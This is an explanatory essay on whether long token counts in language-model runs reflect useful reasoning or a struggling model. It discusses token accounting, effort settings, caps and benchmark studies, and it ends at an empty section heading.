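# Does a High Token Count on a Problem Mean Useful Reasoning or a Struggling Model?

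## What the token count of one run records

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short units such as words or fragments of words. Providers charge by the token, and researchers use the number of tokens as a rough measure of how much work went into an answer. A model may answer one mathematics question in a few hundred tokens and use tens of thousands on the next. The longer attempt may contain reasoning that the answer needed, or the model may have been stuck.

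A run here means one attempt by one model at one problem, which is a single item of a benchmark (a standard test set), such as a mathematics question or a software task. Token use is the number of tokens the run consumes. These tokens are of several kinds, and the mix for a single answer differs greatly from the mix for an hour of automated programming.

### Reasoning, output and re-read input

Most leading models now generate working text before the visible answer. OpenAI says in its developer guide that this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The user doesn't see these reasoning tokens but pays for them as output. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to its Claude models, gives a sample usage record with 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens. Reasoning used 312 of the output tokens, which left about 36 for the visible answer. Computation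 done when a model answers, rather than when it is trained, is called test-time compute.

Most of the cost of a single answer goes to reasoning tokens when a model runs with reasoning switched on. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) calculated their share of the cost across seven benchmarks and found a median of 94.7%.

Agents are different. An agent is a model working in a loop: it issues a command or opens a file, receives the result, and decides on the next step. The full sequence of steps and results is its trajectory. Each step is a separate call to the model, and the model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it sends the whole history again every time. Providers soften this by caching, which means storing the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less to reuse it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for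 Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one call as

$$C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O$$

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the new input written to it, U the new input left uncached, O the output, and each p the price per token of that kind. The cost of a run is the sum over its calls. A single answer has one call, little input and a large O. An agent has many calls, and R grows with each of them.

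Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and resends its full history with each call. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, 300 of them written by the model. After 50 steps, the history holds 60,000 tokens, but the input summed over all 50 calls is about 1.7 million. The output is 15,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total. After 100 steps, the summed input is almost 6 million tokens, about three and a half times as much as after 50.

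Real use shows a similar pattern. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examines ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cached re-reads made up 94.75% of nearly a billion tokens and output made up 0.36%, so the agent re-read about 260 tokens for each one it wrote. Re-reads make up a smaller share of the cost, because an output token costs 50 to 100 times as much as a cached read in the price list that Park and colleagues used. Park and colleagues found that cached reads accounted for 13% to 30% of the cost in the shortest runs and 53% to 73% in the longest. The common claim that agents spend most of their money on re-reading therefore holds only for long runs.

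An agent's total token count mostly reflects how many steps it took and how much text it carried at each. A large file opened at the fifth step is counted again at every later step, whether or not it was useful, and Park and colleagues found that agents later referred to only 27% of the tokens their tools returned. Reasoning can also be counted twice, first as output and then as input, because on many models it stays in the history. The total also depends on how much context the agent started with. In the Claude Code data, the context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of the tokens counted for a task were left over from earlier work. Benchmarks usually avoid this leftover context by starting each task afresh, but they still count files and reasoning repeatedly. A finding that failed agents used more tokens therefore needs to specify which tokens before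 it can be read as a finding about reasoning.

### Effort settings and token caps

Developers have two main controls over length, and the two work quite differently.

An effort setting influences how much a model writes but doesn't fix the amount. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and at any level the model still writes less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects everything the model writes, including tool calls, so an agent on low effort also takes fewer actions. Levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models. Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5.

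When a run reaches its token cap, the system cuts it off or forces an answer. Reasoning counts towards the cap, so a run can reach it, and be billed in full, before the answer begins. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows how much a cap can distort a score. He gave the small open model Qwen3-8B the 1,319 school-level word problems of the GSM8K test and changed only the cap. At 8 tokens the model scored 0.08%. At 256 it scored 51.55%, with 59.2% of runs cut off, and at 1,024 it scored 93.18%, with almost none cut off. With reasoning switched on and a cap of 256, every run ended during the reasoning and the score was 8.4%.

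If a run hits its token cap, its recorded length is only a lower bound on the length it would have reached. Many such runs fail only because they were cut off before the answer, and they all have the same recorded length, which affects the shape of the distribution of token counts. In a data set with many capped runs, long runs can fail for a reason unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

Caps also count different things. Anthropic's limit on output applies to each call separately, so it doesn't cap an agent's whole run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, capped each run at between 5 million and 100 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning. Its main experiment also limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, so a run could have millions of tokens left and still hit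 the reasoning limit on one call.

### Four comparisons that look alike

"Longer runs do worse" can mean at least four things, depending on what the speaker has compared with what.

The token count of one run may be compared with another model's count on the same problem. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same question from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Both reached the right answer by a similar route, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. The difference is useful to someone choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether Gemini was struggling, because 11,749 may be an ordinary count for Gemini. Models also differ consistently in token use when they work as agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified,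 a set of 500 real software issues with tests to check the repairs. The models' ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 tasks that all of them solved as on the 100 that all of them failed.

The comparison may also be between effort settings of one model, which can show whether a higher setting is worth buying for a given kind of work. The results are mixed. Wani and colleagues report that moving GPT-5.2 from medium to extra-high effort raised its score by 2.3 percentage points on AIME 2025 and lowered it by half a point on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved from high to maximum effort, gained 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and lost 1.7 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. These differences are small (AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so 2.3 points is less than one question), and because they are averages, they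 don't show whether a particular long answer is sound.

Bai and colleagues compared a model's token use across tasks, averaging over repeated runs. The task that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, and tasks that used more tokens had lower accuracy. A problem's difficulty for a model can be measured from the solve rate, the share of the model's runs on that problem that are correct. If a model gets a question right in six runs out of eight, its solve rate is 0.75, and the question's difficulty for that model is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. The same question may be trivial for another model.

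The last comparison is between repeated runs of one model on one problem. Models sample their words partly at random, so length varies even when the question stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times each on every AIME question, and the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. Only this comparison can show whether a longer run is less likely to be right than the same model's other runs on the same problem. Bai and colleagues studied four agent runs for each model and task, and found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Their comparison between tasks gave a rather different result, though the models and tasks were the same.

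The easiest evidence to collect is a pooled comparison, which mixes variation between problems with variation between runs. For example, a researcher might ask a model 100 different questions once each, then compare the average length of the 70 correct answers with that of the 30 wrong ones. The two groups contain different questions, so a gap in length may come from the questions alone.

A same-problem comparison looks at correct and incorrect runs on the same question. If the six correct runs in the example above average 4,000 reasoning tokens and the two wrong ones average 5,000, the wrong runs were 25% longer, and the difficulty of the question can't be the reason. This method excludes many questions, because a question that the model always or never solves doesn't have both correct and incorrect runs to compare. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a related method that keeps those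 questions. It rescales each run's length against the correct runs on the same question, then measures accuracy for each band of length. Accuracy depended on length mainly for the partly solvable questions and hardly at all for the easy or hopeless ones. This is partly unavoidable, because accuracy can't vary much when almost every run is right or almost every run is wrong.

### Observed length and imposed length

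A run can be long because the model kept writing on its own or because someone made it write more. When the model sets the length, a link between length and accuracy is only a correlation, even if every run is on the same problem. For example, a mistaken approach early in a run could cause both the extra length and the wrong answer. Finding out what the extra tokens do requires an experiment that changes the length and measures the result.

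*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares runs of different lengths both with and without matching them. Among unmatched runs, longer ones were less often right, and for one small Qwen model the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. The paper then pairs runs that answered the same question and followed the same plan, with one run at least 1.5 times as long as the other. For the 13 reasoning models it groups as independently trained, the difference in accuracy on a mathematics benchmark shrank to half a percentage point. The paired comparison is still observational, but it is much more tightly controlled.

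A model rewrote existing reasoning in a concise and a verbose form with the same content. The tested model then had to answer from one of the two, with the numbers blanked out. The verbose form typically helped by 1 to 4 points. But the imposed text may not resemble what the tested model would have written. In a pilot check, that model would have rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites.

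Effort settings and token caps also affect the length of a run. A higher effort setting changes what the model does as well as how many tokens it uses, and a low cap can cut off the answer along with the unneeded tokens.

### What a long run leaves open

Judging the answer from a long run and deciding whether to use more tokens require different evidence. If longer runs tend to be less accurate, that correlation is enough to lower confidence in a long answer, whatever its cause. Deciding whether to use more tokens depends on whether they would improve the answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes findings that accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls, and that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. There are at least four explanations for such findings.

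One view is that longer runs are productive. Hard problems need long working, and a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget, as McFadyen and colleagues put it. Another view is that length marks difficulty, because models write most on the problems they are most likely to get wrong, regardless of what the extra tokens do. A third is that the extra tokens themselves cause errors. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes models that reach the correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. Wang and Reid conclude that length is less informative than content, and that what matters is whether the additional text does something useful, such as checking a result.

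## The case that longer runs are useful reasoning

On the view that longer runs are productive, a model uses more tokens on some problems because they need more work, just as votes take longer to count in a large election than in a small one. The extra tokens don't mean that the model is struggling. For a few simple problems, there is a mathematical proof that the extra work is necessary. For ordinary benchmarks, the evidence comes from experiments that give models larger or smaller token budgets and compare the scores.

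### Problems that need more steps as they grow

A language model can combine only a limited amount of information when it produces one token. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit with an abstract model called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. In BAPO, the text read so far can be divided at any point, and the model has to combine the two parts to produce the next token. Only two things can pass from the first part to the second: a summary of $a$ bits, which can't depend on the second part, and up to $b$ individual tokens that the model looks up. A problem is BAPO-easy if a single step can solve it with $a$ and $b$ fixed, however long the input becomes, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

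Finding the largest number in a list is easy in this sense. Wherever the line falls, the model has to look up only one token from before it, the largest number there, and compare that with the numbers after it. This is true whether the list has ten entries or ten thousand.

Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s is hard because the model needs the number of 1s before the line, and the range of possible counts grows with the string while the summary stays the same size. A 3-bit summary can take 8 values, so if the part before the line could contain any of 9 different counts, at least two strings with different counts must share a summary. Looking up a few digits doesn't help, because the proof uses two strings in which those digits are the same. For some ending, the two strings have different correct answers, but the model has the same information about both, so it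 must get one of them wrong.

Written reasoning avoids the limit by splitting the problem into easy steps. To count the 1s, each step needs only the running total and the next digit. But Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, whatever method the model uses, the number of reasoning tokens must be $\Omega(n)$, meaning it grows at least in proportion to the string's length $n$. If the reasoning is much shorter, there are two strings with different answers that look the same at every step, so the model writes the same reasoning for both. The paper also gives a counting method that needs about $n \log n$ tokens, so the minimum can't be far above the bound. Similar lower bounds hold for finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and for deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

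Some hard problems can be solved with reasoning shorter than their input. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, and the task is to report where a given number of jumps leads. One token per jump is enough, even when the list has far more entries than there are jumps. The length of the reasoning then depends on how many steps need the result of the step before.

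Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the three problems with linear lower bounds in sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 examples of each size. With reasoning switched off, accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. At low, medium and high effort, accuracy stayed close to perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly linearly with problem size. By contrast, when the task was to find the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2 was almost always right without reasoning, and with reasoning on, its token use levelled off as the lists grew.

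The bound is a minimum, and models can use far more tokens than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on a string of 101 digits, and on the longer strings it was right only about three-quarters of the time. GPT-5.2 also uses some tokens it doesn't need. In a further test, Tomlinson and colleagues turned off its internal reasoning and asked it for exactly 50, 100 or 200 words of visible working. On the pair-finding and network problems, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words brought accuracy close to perfect even at the largest size. They see this as a sign of "significant inefficiencies" in the internal reasoning. Some of a long run on these problems is unavoidable, but we can't tell from the theory how much of any particular run is.

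### Budgets that cut reasoning short

Most benchmark questions have no natural measure of size, so experiments on them vary the token cap. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B answered 512 of the GSM8K word problems under two caps. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no correct answer wrong. On the full test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected no answers and made one wrong. The average length rose only from 290 tokens to 293, because the model had almost always finished by itself before reaching 1,024. The tokens it wrote between 256 and its natural stopping point were clearly useful. Whether still longer reasoning would have helped is unknown, since the model wrote hardly any.

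How much a low token cap hurts accuracy depends on the problems. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two large open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Kimi K2, with a budget of about 2,000 tokens. The models scored 51% and 63% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, but both scored zero on the harder AIME 2025. Their AIME responses averaged 2,048 tokens, which looks like the cap itself, so probably no run finished.

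Despite these zeros, GPT-5.4 Mini solved 37% of AIME questions with an average of 1,714 tokens, so not every model needs more than 2,000. Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised redundant tokens in overlong answers. Its average length on AIME fell from 7,737 tokens to 3,276, and it still solved a third of the questions. The original runs were longer than necessary, though cutting them off at 2,000 tokens would probably have made most of them fail.

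### Budgets of millions of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. On their five main benchmarks, the caps were roughly 10 to 600 times the lowest budgets in common use. Their software replaced old parts of the history with summaries so a run could continue after filling the model's context window (the text it can take in at once). A model could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. Each of six models attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, it was told whether each submission was right, and in the other five it received only a neutral acknowledgement. The study also reused earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, but doesn't report a comparable gain for them.

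| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | State of the curves at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | The two oldest models flattened early; most later ones still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Most flattened, always above the usual budget |
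| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software issues | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | All six flattened within the usual budget |
| Capture-the-flag | 71 hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | All ten models still rising |
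| The Last Ones | One simulated network attack in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | Three of five models still rising |

The gains are measured from the top of the usual range to the study's cap. "Still rising" means a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

FrontierMath had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were tiny partly because the token budget increased little. Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro already run to about 16 million tokens, and the study's budget was just under twice that. HealthBench is the exception, because its scores hardly changed even though its cap was over 600 times the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, revise its work or check a result with tools.

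Newer models made better use of the large budgets. The researchers could compare model generations task by task on six of the seven benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, counting a task as solved if at least two runs succeeded. They also solved those tasks more consistently on five of the six, and used fewer output tokens per solved task on four. Performance can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off before 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appears to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed a large share of the attack.

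The scoring method favours long runs. A run counts as solved from its first correct submission, even if the model later changes its answer, so the curves can never fall. When the researchers scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then changed it.

Much of the extra budget also went on new attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. News that an answer is wrong is information that more reasoning can't supply. (Whether fresh starts would have made better use of the same tokens is a separate question.)

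In a 2026 note, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, described another problem with such curves. A researcher can score one long run at successive points or make separate runs with different token caps. The two methods agree only if the cap doesn't affect the early part of a run. McFadyen and colleagues used the first method, so their FrontierMath result at 1 million tokens comes from runs that had 10 million available. If the models paced themselves for 10 million, the curve understates what they could do with a cap of 1 million and exaggerates the gain from a larger cap.

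### Larger tasks and more effort on the same task

Models use many more tokens per task than they did when reasoning models first appeared. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons for this. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or they may be spending more on a given task relative to what a person would cost. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second.

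Suppose an agent spends $5 on a job that would take an engineer one hour and cost $100, and $40 on a job that would take an engineer eight hours and cost $800. At the same price per token, the agent used eight times as many tokens on the longer job, but both runs cost 5% of the human price. The higher cost isn't evidence that the agent had more trouble with the longer job. If a later model spends $40 on the one-hour job, the length of the job can't explain the increase.

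Redwood Research expects agents to follow this proportional pattern up to a certain task length. Beyond that length, returns fall, and in work that is easy to check, a task twice as long might take eight times the compute. For a more capable model, the proportional range extends to longer tasks. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks at a steady share of the human cost, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a partial exception. The graphs that illustrate this conjecture use invented data. Still, the distinction is useful for checking claims that long agent runs are a sign of trouble, since a run may be long because the task contained a lot of work.

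### Diminishing returns at higher effort

When a benchmark's questions are fixed, longer answers mean that models are using more tokens on the same work. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models released between May 2024 and November 2026, each at its highest effort setting, on 50 questions about analog circuits. The best score rose from 29% to 98%. Over the same period, fully correct answers to the same questions grew so much longer that they cost more even though token prices fell.

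The last few points cost the most to gain. Each model answered every question three times, and at November 2026 prices the whole set cost less than $3 for a score of about 88% and $8 for about 95%. The final 3.5 points cost another $20. The top scorer, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, which has the same price per token. These figures compare different models, so the higher scores also reflect better models, not just longer answers.

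Wani and colleagues compare effort settings within one model, which comes closer to isolating the tokens. Their Token Economy Score (TES) divides the accuracy that reasoning adds by the factor by which it multiplies the tokens:

$$\text{TES} = \frac{A_r - A_b}{T_r / T_b}$$

Here A is accuracy in percent and T is the average number of tokens generated. The label r refers to the model with reasoning, and b refers to the baseline without it. If reasoning raises accuracy by five percentage points and uses five times as many tokens as the baseline, the score is 1.

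On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 8.0 at medium effort and 3.8 at extra-high. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 1.3 and 0.3. The published figures imply that medium effort added four or five points on MMLU-Pro, using three to four times the tokens of the baseline, and that extra-high effort then added 1.5 points, using about six times as many tokens again. Moving from high to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's score by 1.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3 on GPQA Diamond, with roughly 1.7 times the tokens in each case. In a few other cases, a higher setting lowered the score.

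The type of task mattered more than its nominal difficulty. Reasoning improved scores most per token on AIME, programming and instruction following, where each step constrains the next. It improved them least on tests of knowledge, because a model can't reliably work out a fact it never learned. This may also explain the small improvement per token on HealthBench, although McFadyen and colleagues say the automated grader or their agent software could also explain it.

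### Why a useful budget can still produce bad long runs

The budget experiments report average gains, which don't show that the longest runs under a given budget were the productive ones. The budget sets a maximum length, but a run's actual length depends partly on whether the model has found an answer.

Suppose a model makes 100 runs with a cap of 1 million tokens. Fifty succeed, and the other 50 reach the cap without an answer. With a cap of 10 million, 12 of those 50 also succeed. The larger budget raises the score from 50% to 62%, and all 12 added successes needed the extra tokens. Yet only 12 of the 50 runs longer than 1 million tokens are right, while all the shorter ones are. The larger budget may well be worth paying for, but an answer from a long run still deserves less trust than one from a short run.

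This objection mostly doesn't apply to the counting experiments, where GPT-5.2's longer runs came from larger instances and were nearly all correct. It does apply to the agent runs in McFadyen and colleagues' study. When models received feedback, a run ended at its first correct answer, so the 13% of TerminalBench runs that used all 10 million tokens had necessarily failed. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of the runs with feedback ran out of tokens, while 31% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. A higher token cap alone would not have helped that 31%, because those runs stopped before reaching the cap.

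When the budget stays the same, the link between reasoning length and success varies by model. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) compares the number of reasoning steps in successful and failed attempts at difficult coding tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ tended to succeed with fewer steps, with rank correlations of −0.58 and −0.52 between steps and success. The link was weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did better when it took more steps. These comparisons pool different tasks, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the negative correlations. They can't easily explain the Gemini result, which is the better evidence that longer reasoning sometimes helps.

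## The case that longer runs are a sign of difficulty

A hard problem can make a run both longer and more likely to fail. Most failures then come from hard problems and most successes from easy ones, so failed runs are longer on average even if the extra tokens did no harm. On this view, a long run is a good reason to doubt the answer, but cutting the run short wouldn't have made the answer right.

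### Chemistry and physics in the Microsoft study

In the Microsoft Research study *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote that longer output from the same model "can sometimes be an indicator of models struggling". They tested five reasoning models and four conventional models, which answer without a separate reasoning phase, all from 2024 and early 2025. The eight tasks covered competition mathematics, science questions, calendar planning, two classic search problems, mazes and maps. The researchers ran most questions five times and counted reasoning and output tokens together.

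The remark about struggling is based mainly on GPQA Diamond, which has 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology. All five reasoning models used more tokens and did much worse on chemistry than on physics.

| Reasoning model | Tokens, chemistry | Tokens, physics | Accuracy, chemistry | Accuracy, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19,384 | 18,057 | 64.5% | 92.6% |
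| DeepSeek R1 | 6,828 | 3,268 | 56.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 6,662 | 5,334 | 56.3% | 90.5% |
| o1 | 4,979 | 2,161 | 66.9% | 90.2% |
| o3-mini | 11,100 | 3,304 | 66.2% | 91.9% |

Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many of the physics questions reduce to simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge and specialised steps such as breaking down a reaction. A model that lacks the knowledge can write for a long time without finding the answer. This fits the common-cause view well, but it doesn't show that the extra tokens lowered accuracy, because the chemistry and physics runs were on different questions.

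The figures are also less consistent than the remark suggests. From physics to chemistry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's token use rose by only 7% and o3-mini's more than tripled, yet their accuracy fell by similar amounts. On biology, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking did worse than on physics while using fewer tokens. The four conventional models showed the opposite pattern, each writing the most on physics, its best subject. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 430 tokens on physics with 57.9% accuracy and 337 tokens on chemistry with 37.4% accuracy. This is probably because physics solutions have more steps to write down, so length depends on the kind of problem as well as its difficulty.

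Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, their blog post about the study, make a stronger claim: even for the same model, longer outputs are less accurate on average. They sorted the GPQA answers of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini by length, and accuracy was lower among the longer ones. But this is a pooled comparison, and the groups of longer answers may simply contain more chemistry. (The post and the full study also contradict each other on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1 used more tokens on AIME 2025, so that comparison is best left aside.)

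Omni-MATH, one of the benchmarks that grade their problems by difficulty, contains 4,428 olympiad-level problems. As difficulty rose, reasoning models used more tokens and scored lower, while conventional models' token use stayed flat and their accuracy fell more steeply. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make a model write more. Reasoning models write more on hard problems because their training has taught them to keep working, and the extra work seems to have slowed the fall in accuracy here.

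The study's satisfiability problems, known as 3SAT, ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Harder instances took more tokens, and Balachandran and colleagues write that more tokens need not mean higher accuracy, "probably due to increase in difficulty levels". This is the common-cause argument, that difficulty both raises token use and lowers accuracy. However, reasoning models also used many tokens on one group of instances that counted as easy but had twice as many conditions per variable as the hard ones.

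### How difficulty alone makes wrong runs longer

Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each.

| | Correct runs | Wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 9 runs of 2,000 tokens | 1 run of 2,000 tokens |
| Hard problem | 2 runs of 12,000 tokens | 8 runs of 10,000 tokens |
| Average over both problems | about 3,800 tokens | about 9,100 tokens |

When the two problems are pooled, the wrong runs are 2.4 times as long as the correct ones. But correct and wrong runs don't differ in length on the easy problem, and the correct runs are longer on the hard one. The pooled gap arises because eight of the nine wrong runs are from the hard problem and nine of the eleven correct runs are from the easy one.

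The size of this effect has a simple formula. Suppose that every problem has the same number of runs and that, on each problem, right and wrong runs have the same average length. Then the pooled gap is

$$\bar{L}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{L}_{\text{right}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, L)}{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}$$

where $s$ is a problem's solve rate, $L$ is the average length of its runs, $\bar{s}$ is the average solve rate, and Cov is the covariance across problems. The covariance is negative whenever problems with lower solve rates tend to have longer runs, and the pooled gap is then positive. If all ten runs on the hard problem had used 10,400 tokens, which is their average, the formula would give a gap of about 5,900 tokens. The gap in the table is about 5,300. It is a little smaller because the correct runs on the hard problem are the longer ones, which works in the other direction.

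A simple example shows why a reasoning model might behave like this. Suppose it tries one approach after another, at 1,000 tokens each, until it reaches an answer it accepts. On an easy problem, half the approaches produce such an answer, so the average run is 2,000 tokens long. On a hard problem, one in ten approaches does, so the average run is 10,000 tokens long. Suppose also that an accepted answer is right 90% of the time on the easy problem and 20% of the time on the hard one, however many approaches the model tried first. Across the two problems, longer runs will then be wrong more often, but among runs on the same problem, length won't predict whether the answer is right.

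In the two-problem table, someone who sees only the token count can be fairly confident in a 2,000-token answer and should doubt a 10,000-token one. But someone who runs the hard problem several times and keeps the shortest answer will always pick a wrong one, and a cap of 10,000 tokens would remove the only two correct runs. The same applies to coding agents, since a difficult repair may take more steps and fail more often.

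### Wrong answers on a logic textbook

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report pooled evidence in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*. They asked 17 models to translate 327 definitions, theorems and examples from a logic textbook into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The best pass rate was 20.3%. With reasoning switched on, models used substantially more reasoning tokens on incorrect translations than on correct ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that failing models tend to "overthink", and that more test-time compute alone won't solve the task.

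The published pass rates suggest another explanation. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 17.6% of its runs and solved 22.6% of the items (about 74) at least once in three tries. It never solved the other 253 or so. Those unsolved items produced about 760 of its roughly 810 wrong runs, so about 94% of the wrong runs have no correct run on the same item to compare with. Comparing the average lengths of correct and wrong runs is therefore almost entirely a comparison between two different sets of textbook items.

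The items also differ greatly in size. The average item requires six or seven Lean declarations (separate definitions or statements), and the largest requires 57. A run passes only if every declaration matches the reference version, so a model that gets each declaration right 90% of the time will pass an item with 20 declarations only 12% of the time. Larger items presumably need more reasoning too. Opus 4.6 passed short textbook items 12.5 percentage points more often than the rest, and long ones 10.9 points less often.

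Reasoning also did not lower the scores overall. Opus 4.6 passed 16.8% of runs without reasoning and 17.6% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 15.0% to 17.9%. These gains are small, and reasoning may have spoiled some answers while rescuing others. But if long reasoning were the main reason for failure, switching it off should have raised the pass rate. The results better support Feng and colleagues' claim that extra compute brings little on this task.

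Chance also makes average lengths less reliable on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on AIME 2024, changing only the random seed, and accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points. The test has 30 questions, so a model that solves a third of them gives only ten correct answers per pass, and the average length of those answers depends heavily on which ten it happened to solve. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten passes for a stable accuracy score, and the same precaution makes sense for lengths.

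### Token use along a scale of difficulty

The common-cause view requires that models write more on harder problems. The broadest evidence that they do comes from *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a Meta benchmark of 820 problems that rely on widely available knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning. In one problem, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letter is probably a fake, because its letterhead includes a ZIP code and the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963.

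Patel and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. Apart from a correction for lenient or strict graders and a noise term, their model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j\,(\theta_i - b_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on problem $j$ as a fraction of full marks, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, and $b_j$ is the problem's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is one half. The slope $a_j$ measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers treated each thinking level of a model as a separate test-taker and fitted the scale to 53 test-takers.

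Patel and colleagues report that the average number of tokens per problem rose steadily with difficulty for essentially every model, whatever its thinking level. The rise was roughly exponential, so each equal step up in difficulty multiplied the tokens by about the same factor. They calculated difficulty from scores alone, so token counts can't have influenced it. However, the token count includes the input, and some problems come with images or PDF files. Problems about documents are among the harder ones, so part of the rise may come from longer inputs.

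Extra tokens still helped on GIM. Moving from low to high thinking raised the estimated ability of models on every type of problem with enough data to measure, from a gain of 0.33 on geography to 0.81 on reasoning about time. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 overall. On a problem with $a_j = 1$ where the model would have earned half marks at low thinking, that gain raises the expected score to just over 70%. So in the same data set, problems that used more tokens tended to have lower scores, even though higher thinking levels used more tokens and had higher scores. The gains shrank at the highest thinking levels. GPT-5.4 Pro improved by only 0.012 between high and extra-high, well within the margin of error.

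GPT-5.4's average raw score dropped from 0.620 at high thinking to 0.616 at extra-high. Patel and colleagues attribute the drop to timeouts and cut-off responses, which become more common as runs get longer. When they treated those runs as missing instead of wrong, extra-high thinking scored slightly higher than high.

### When reasoning makes no difference to the score

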